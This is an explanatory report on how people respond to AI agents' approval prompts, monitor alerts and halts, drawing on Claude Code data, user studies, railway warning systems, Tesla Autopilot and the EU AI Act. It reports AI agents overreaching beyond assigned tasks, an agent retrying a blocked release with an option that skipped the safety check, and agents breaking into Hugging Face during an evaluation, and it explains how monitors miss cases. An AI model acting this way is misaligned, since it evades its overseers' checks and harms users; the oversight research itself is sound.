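An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in steps by running commands, editing files or using websites on a person's behalf. Many agents ask for permission before some of these steps. Since 2025, companies that make agents and outside researchers have published figures on how people answer these requests.

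### Approvals, alerts and halts

An approval prompt asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, showed these prompts by default for most commands and file changes, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" requires the user's active supervision, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

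An automatic monitor is a second program that checks an AI system's actions and alerts the person only to those it finds doubtful. Yan (2026) tested a monitor like this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where a language model reviewed 18 actions by a simulated assistant, allowed eight, and referred the other ten to the user.

When an agent halts, it has already stopped, and a person has to decide whether and how it continues. Claude Code can halt in "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the decisions go back to the user. If there is no user to ask, the program ends.

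Most of the published figures are for approval prompts. Yan's study includes some results for monitor alerts, but Anthropic's two posts on auto mode don't cover what people do after a halt. The closest measurements of that come from cars.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

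Users may well approve prompts without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't establish that they do. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, a user who reads every prompt and rejects only the unsafe ones will approve 99%, while a user who approves everything unread will approve 100%. Most of what a programming agent asks to do is routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so careful and careless users would both have high approval rates. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were unsafe and count how many of those requests were approved.

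The same post includes a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so they do reject some of what the agent proposes. But the gap is partly due to the difference in what they are judging. People can reject a plan because they would like the work done differently, whereas there is seldom much to dislike in a request to run a test.

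Programmers say they are selective about what they let AI agents do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The participants' permission decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access and much less so with sensitive data or destructive actions. Time pressure and trust also affected how closely they looked. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since those approvals may only reflect fatigue.

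Some prompts also give an attentive reader too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the prompt does not show that code.

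In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. The reports only cover things that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but they do show that many users turn the prompts off.

### How automatic approval grows

Claude Code users can turn prompts off for one kind of command or for a whole session. This is more like isolating the Automatic Warning System than cancelling one of its warnings, because the prompts no longer appear.

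According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule letting shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without an approval prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run freely, which it considers nearly the same thing. It does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

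Experience seems to make people more likely to approve everything automatically. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of February 2026. Experienced users do so in over 40%, according to a repost of the study's findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to another repost, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Singapore Consensus takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. The Decoder, however, pointed out that experienced users give the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. To settle the matter, we would need to know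 whether the interruptions came at the right moments, which a count can't show. A user may interrupt to stop the agent from deleting something, or just to change a file's name.

According to the study, part of the trend may come from users adjusting a new product to their taste, since Claude Code prompted them about every action by default. Turning off prompts is reasonable for a throwaway project but riskier on a live customer database, and the totals include both kinds of use.

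### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's post announcing auto mode as the default also describes an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, which the approval rate alone doesn't show. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

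The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six commands that the check had allowed, so adding their reviews to it would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This would fit with people paying less attention as prompts repeat, and Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogues that found this effect. But Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to insert the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least from the beginning.

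The 13.6% figure has other limitations. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own. They knew they were being assessed, but not on what. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they rejected, so some of the 143 catches may have been rejections for other reasons. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product.

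Even so, 86% is a high approval rate for a command that was supposed to be obviously dangerous. Programmers working on their own systems would presumably do better, but they would have to do several times better for manual approval to look like a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic's automatic check did less well on a harder set of examples in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The company wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed each action.

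### People who read the prompt and approved it anyway

Yan's study had 113 participants without a professional software background, and it used actions that anybody could understand. A simulated assistant worked through a day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks it had been given. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

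One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. A second group saw only the ten that the language model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing for each kind whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it. The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when a prompt for it appeared.

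| Action beyond the task | Every action prompted | Model referred it | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
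| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that answered every prompt approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, or about 73% of all prompts, so it was not pressing "allow" each time. Among the overreaching actions, participants approved the harmless phone call far more often than the public post.

Not every approval here should count as a lapse of attention, since many participants probably thought that confirming the flight was helpful. Yan classified an action as overreach if nobody had asked for it, but a user can sensibly welcome something he did not ask for. Between a fifth and a third of the first group also approved letting strangers see their travel plans or permanently deleting a work record, and those approvals are harder to defend.

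Seven of the monitor's ten alerts were justified because they concerned overreach, but people still approved those actions 46% of the time. The prompt gave the same plain description of the action as the other groups' prompts, so these results do not show how people would respond to an alert that explained what the monitor found wrong.

The group that set its own rules had the weakest protection, which surprised Yan. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions until later, and then approved most of what came up. Selection explains some of the difference, because anybody who chose "never" for private information got no prompt about it, so the people who did get one were less worried to begin with. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of overreach still went through even after counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, compared with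 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Yan also added some participants to this group late in the study, without random assignment.

Participants felt in control under all three designs, including the one that let the most overreach through.

### When prompts became rarer

If people answer prompts badly because they get too many, one remedy is to ask them less often. Anthropic has tried this in two ways. The first was sandboxing, which lets the agent work without asking inside certain folders and with approved internet servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It gives no figure for how carefully people read the remaining prompts, so the result doesn't show whether they answered them any better.

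Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The 97% approval rate therefore applies to an arrangement the company is moving its users away from.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is the only published comparison of its kind from a working product, but users chose their own mode, and those who picked auto mode may have been doing different work. The sample included only flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data, so the percentages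 don't measure how common such harm is overall.

Yan's results show no sign that receiving fewer prompts made people more careful with the ones that remained. People who set their own rules received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and those with the monitor received ten, but neither group was stricter about overreach than the people who had to answer every prompt. The gap between the monitor group and the full-prompt group is too small, for groups of 44 and 34 people, to be good evidence that fewer prompts make people more lenient.

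A session of 18 prompts lasting about eleven minutes is probably too short for this kind of fatigue to develop. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day for months might benefit far more from having most of them removed, but nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this.

### Checking finished work

People also supervise agents by looking over the result, with no prompt to mark the danger. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills working with a coding agent. Each had six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and in two it was wrong but passed them. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

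Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The survey of train drivers had the same weakness because it also relied on what people noticed about themselves.

The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. The successful tasks also had a larger share of time without typing, presumably because people had stopped to read and think. The extra five minutes were not all spent on checking, since repairing a defect also takes time.

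Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The researchers found no association between experience with AI agents and success at resolving the defects. Someone who has supervised agents for a year has had a lot of practice at accepting their work, but perhaps not much at finding errors in it.

Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them the real results of their first three tasks. That may have made them more careful, though they had also had more practice with the interface.

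This study gives only limited evidence about how long a warning keeps its effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. For the 9% to reflect a real effect, an old warning would have to leave people much worse off than no warning, which seems unlikely. The 11 tasks also came from only six people, so I would treat the 9% as a reason to run a larger study.

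Supervision can also work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example into buying extras. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. But they also focused on what the agent was doing and became less aware of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions as a result.

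All these experiments used tasks that researchers had made up, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies as a common weakness in this field. They also lasted hours at most.

### A month of reminders and lockouts

Drivers of partly automated cars have answered prompts for longer, and on real roads. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 drivers who each used a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used a system like Tesla's Autopilot before. Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to keep watching the road with hands on the wheel.

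Autopilot checks this by measuring whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly. If it detects nothing for a while, a blue light flashes on the central display with an instruction to apply some force to the wheel. Drivers who do not respond hear one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone while the car slows down. Autopilot is then unavailable for the rest of the trip. These reminders resemble the railway's vigilance device more than AWS. The lockout is a strict halt because the driver cannot resume Autopilot by confirming a message.

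Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders. In 98% of cases the driver ended the sequence at the first stage, with the flashing light. Their behaviour changed during the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
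| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers got more of the mild reminders and fewer of the serious ones. Around the first-stage reminders in week four, they spent more of their time with both hands off the wheel, looked away from the road more, and did more things unrelated to driving. After a reminder ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than in week one. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the sequence, including how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated.

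The reminders worked in that drivers answered them and rarely let them escalate, but they also taught drivers what they could do without consequences. A designer who looked only at the fall in escalated reminders would have missed the second effect, just as one who looked only at approval rates would miss what people had approved.

Drivers ended most reminders just by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they did it with a knee or another part of the body. In 52% of the first-stage cases that the researchers could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a reminder and 56% of the time during it, mainly because the instruction was on the display.

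Four drivers had 16 lockouts in total, and one of them had 12. The fall from nine lockouts in the first week to one in the fourth therefore largely reflects one person learning, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Mueller and colleagues still consider the lockout an effective deterrent for drivers who keep misusing the system.

After five of the 16 lockouts, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. Three of the four drivers did this at least once, and two of them tried within two seconds. The display had just shown a notice that Autopilot was unavailable until the next drive. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the drivers either missed the notice or did not understand it.

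## Would routine AI halt warnings be acknowledged without thought?

A halt warning is a notice that an AI system has stopped or is about to stop. A person can dismiss, confirm or override it. OpenAI describes one for agents that work on a single long task. A monitor reviews everything the agent has done, and can pause the session and alert the user if it finds signs that the agent is getting around a limit the user set. The user examines what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

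No published work seems to compare AI oversight with warnings in train cabs. The comparison here is therefore an argument by analogy, and a good experiment could overturn it.

### Seven conditions from the railway

The railway created, mostly by accident, the conditions that led drivers to cancel the AWS horn without thinking and crews to isolate the equipment. Some of those conditions also apply to AI halt warnings.

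| Condition | On the railway | AI halt warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent warnings | about one a minute in heavy traffic | not yet, though approval prompts are frequent |
| Usually no action needed | the train was often slow enough already | probably shared, because most alarms will be false |
| One sound for many states | same horn for yellow, red and speed restrictions | avoidable, because the warning can be in words |
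| A stop as the price of silence | brakes came on within seconds | shared, because a halted agent waits for an answer |
| One-press answer | one button | depends on the design |
| Off switch within reach | a sealed lever away from the driving seat | shared, and the switch is closer |
| Pressure to avoid delay | Tangmere's crew isolated AWS to avoid a stop | partly shared, through pressure to finish work |

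Designers can keep halts rare, as Claude Code does by halting only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. After a single block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. In a test on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A check that has misinterpreted the task will probably misinterpret the agent's next attempt too, so the chance of three mistakes in a row is higher than the roughly one in 16 million it would be if mistakes were independent. The rule should still filter out most false alarms.

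The limit of 20 works less well for long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent reaches 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. As agents run for longer, more will reach the limit without doing anything wrong, so halts could become more common and less informative.

When an AWS horn needed no action, it was usually still correct, because the signal did show caution even though the driver didn't have to brake yet. An unnecessary AI halt warning is more likely to be a false alarm, with nothing wrong. Drivers learned to press the button without listening, whereas people who get false alarms may keep reading them but learn not to believe them. Making the warning louder or more prominent would do little to make people believe it.

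The meaning of a warning can also change. In one scenario from McLeod and colleagues, the horn triggered by an AWS magnet first alerts drivers to a flood warning board. The board then goes missing, so the horn counts as a fault, and staff later use the same magnet for a temporary speed restriction. Claude Code's users can edit the rules on what the automatic check blocks, so the same notice might refer to different kinds of risk from one month to the next.

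A programmer can turn off prompts from the keyboard. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some time either bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be prompted again about shell commands. Some of those choices will have been narrow and sensible.

Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that its team and business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. If interruptions account for the difference, people with deadlines have a reason to avoid them.

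### One real warning in 112

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Real warnings: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 a day
- False warnings: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a day
- Share that are real: 0.9 ÷ 100.9 = 0.9%, or one in 112

The monitor produces about 101 warnings a day, of which fewer than 1% are real, even though it sounds accurate. Harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false warnings than real ones. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter.

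| Change | Warnings a day | Real ones a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Monitor catches 99% | 101 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.1% | 11 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| Ten dangerous sessions a day | 109 | 9 | 8.3% |

A monitor that misses less barely changes what the person sees, while one that raises fewer false alarms changes it a great deal.

The invented error rates in the example may be too optimistic. Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate is for single actions. If every block produced a warning, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false warning, ten times the rate in the example. The share of dangerous actions a monitor catches also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's check missed 17% of the real cases in the company's earlier evaluation. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human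 Review?* describes an outside test in which the check missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Those scenarios were presumably harder, and the summary is second-hand.

It also matters who receives the warnings. If all 101 go to one team and each takes ten minutes to investigate, that is about 17 hours of work a day, or a little over two full-time jobs, and the team sees a real case almost every day. If they go instead to 2,000 users who run five sessions a day each, a user gets a warning about every 20 days and a real one about every six years. That is too rare to form a reflex, but most of these users would never have seen a correct warning.

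### Why people might dismiss them

A person who dismisses every warning in the example is right more than 99% of the time and finishes more work than a colleague who investigates them. Even an attentive person can therefore learn from experience to dismiss warnings.

A train driver who cancelled the horn and missed a yellow signal usually discovered the mistake within a minute or two, on reaching a red one. Someone who wrongly restarts an AI agent may never discover the mistake, because a leaked file or a weakened security setting can go unnoticed for months.

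The available measurements also suggest that people would acknowledge routine halt warnings without thought. The testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands even though no brake was about to come on. If people restarted halted dangerous sessions at the same rate, only about 12% of the dangerous sessions in the example would stay stopped, although the monitor catches 90%. Restarting a halted agent is a different decision from approving a command, so the true figure could be much higher. But some car drivers tried to switch Autopilot straight back on after it had locked them out.

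### Why they might do better than train drivers

AWS triggered an emergency stop if the driver was slow to cancel a warning, so competent drivers cancelled quickly. That time pressure is partly why the button press became a reflex. A halt warning doesn't have to create the same pressure, because a halted agent can wait for minutes or hours and the user gains nothing by answering in half a second.

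Stopping an agent is also usually less disruptive than stopping a train, because it mostly delays one person's work rather than blocking the line for other trains. There is therefore less pressure to get the agent moving again. This difference shrinks as agents take on longer jobs, and Anthropic thinks that ending a session at every false alarm would be a serious usability problem for long tasks. Some work is also unsafe to interrupt. A stationary train is normally safe, but an agent halted while moving a customer database may leave the data split between two places.

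Unlike the AWS horn, a written warning can include what the agent tried to do and why it was blocked. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission requests, which suggests that people read when there is something to judge. A halt after several blocked attempts is arguably closer to a plan than to a permission request, because the user has to decide how the work should continue.

The agent may write the explanation, which is dangerous because it could give persuasive reasons why a risky action was safe. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automatic check for this reason, but a person who reads the agent's explanation before deciding doesn't have that protection.

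Drivers worked alone, whereas a company can send its halt warnings to a team. OpenAI had a team on call in June 2026, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a security evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The team seems to have considered the alert and misjudged it, rather than acknowledged it automatically. Having more people and more time protects better against automatic acknowledgement than against misjudgement.

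Software can also answer prompts for a person, as auto mode does. Train drivers had nothing comparable. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked the planted command as often late in a session as early, unlike the testers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. This resembles a driver's mode error, since the check connected a real instruction with the wrong action. Unlike a tired person's mistake, a flaw in the check may recur in every session that uses it.

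An agent can also try on its own to bypass a check. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

These arguments apply to different arrangements. If halts are frequent and reach a busy user who can restart the agent with one press, the user is likely to start acknowledging them without thought, as train drivers did with the railway's warnings. If halts are rare and go to people whose job is to investigate them, this is much less likely, and the main concern is that the investigators will wrongly disbelieve a warning.

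### Design options against the rail record

Stopping first and asking afterwards has the best record on the railway, because TPWS brakes a train even if the driver has cancelled the warning. It also keeps users from answering before they are asked, unless the software lets them save a rule for restarting automatically. The driver in McLeod and colleagues' recorder sample did this on the railway, often pressing the button before the horn sounded.

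Some drivers reset TPWS and continued after it had held the brakes on for a minute, so a forced wait is not enough to prevent a hasty restart. The restart control could also require the user to pick, from several descriptions, the one that matches the action the monitor stopped. A correct choice would show that the user had read the warning, but not that the decision to continue was sound.

Requiring a second person for overrides would help only if that person is independent. At Wootton Bassett, the second man in the cab helped the driver disable the protection. A railway signaller makes a better second person because he is outside the cab, can see what the red signal protects, and does not share the driver's wish to get moving. But drivers could reset TPWS without calling the signaller. A company that wants two people to approve a restart has to design it so that one person cannot do it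 alone.

Some evidence also supports using distinct warnings. In a simulator, RSSB's prototype panel helped drivers tell AWS stops from TPWS stops. An AI product could show one notice when an agent tried to delete files outside its folder and another when it had only reached its limit of blocks. This would help people who misunderstand a warning more than people who don't read it.

McLeod and colleagues suggest reducing the number of warnings by using TPWS instead of AWS at permanent speed restrictions. A driver within the limit would hear no warning, and TPWS would brake a train that was going too fast. Auto mode follows the same principle when it blocks an action and lets the agent find another way.

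Reducing warnings can mean missing more real problems, though. Anthropic's check has two stages. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. Adding a slower second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. People may also come to assume that all is safe when they get no warning. In another of McLeod and colleagues' scenarios, a magnet is missing, and a driver who expects a warning brakes late because none sounds.

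A company could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting unannounced test cases among the real warnings. This would measure what reviewers do, rather than what they know, which is all that rules tests like the railway's measure. In the invented example, five planted warnings a day would give about 150 results in a month, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about eight percentage points. They would also raise the share of warnings that deserve a "stop" from under 1% to almost 6%. But reviewers may start to assume that an alarming warning is a test, so the planted cases have to look like real ones, and reviewers have to treat every case as real until they have stopped it.

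It is easier to count every isolation in software than it was on Tangmere, where neither the seal nor the recorder revealed what the crews were doing. Anthropic already counts the sessions that start with permission checks bypassed. But somebody has to read the counts routinely, which West Coast Railways did not do, and have the authority to act on them.

The railway also limits how fast and how far a train may travel while its equipment is isolated. An agent running without checks could similarly be confined to a sandbox, with the checks returning at the next session. Auto mode applies a related limit by suspending users' broadest "always allow" rules while it is on. It also refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets outside the company, and a user who insists has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode for one action removes the automatic check from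 all later ones, much as Tangmere's crew lost TPWS when they only wanted to release an AWS brake.

### Permission that expires

With a dead-man switch, named after devices like the foot pedal in a train cab, the agent's permission to run expires at fixed intervals, and the agent stops unless a person renews it. Unlike most of the options so far, the switch doesn't depend on a monitor noticing something wrong, so it works even if the monitor has missed the danger or somebody has turned the monitor off. With a four-hour interval, an agent whose supervisor has walked away runs for four more hours at most, and two on average if the supervisor leaves at a random moment.

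One objection is that renewing also becomes a habit. A train driver can respond to the vigilance device every time and still miss the yellow signals, and the Tesla drivers kept responding to their reminders while watching the road less.

The objection is right that users will renew an expiring permission without thinking, but the expiry can still stop an agent that its user has abandoned. The interval has to balance these two problems. Renewal every 15 minutes leaves an agent unattended only briefly, but it requires 32 presses in an eight-hour day, which encourages users to press without thinking. Renewal every four hours requires only two presses, but an abandoned agent could run for up to four hours. With either interval, software must not be able to renew the permission, because a user could then write a short program to do it automatically, much as a driver could hold down the pedal with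 a weight.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both stopping an AI system and over-relying on it in its article on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Most programming agents are probably outside that category.

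The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the danger of stopping partway through a task, such as moving a database, as well as the danger of an agent running out of control. The supplier must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

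Article 14 mainly covers a person stopping the machine. It has no specific rule on how a person restarts a system that has stopped itself, and it does not require anyone to measure how often overseers miss a dangerous case. The railway evidence suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since the driver at Wootton Bassett knew the rule he broke.

The article is stricter about some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Separate verification rules out the arrangement in Tangmere's cab, where the second man simply did what the first man wanted.

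The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.
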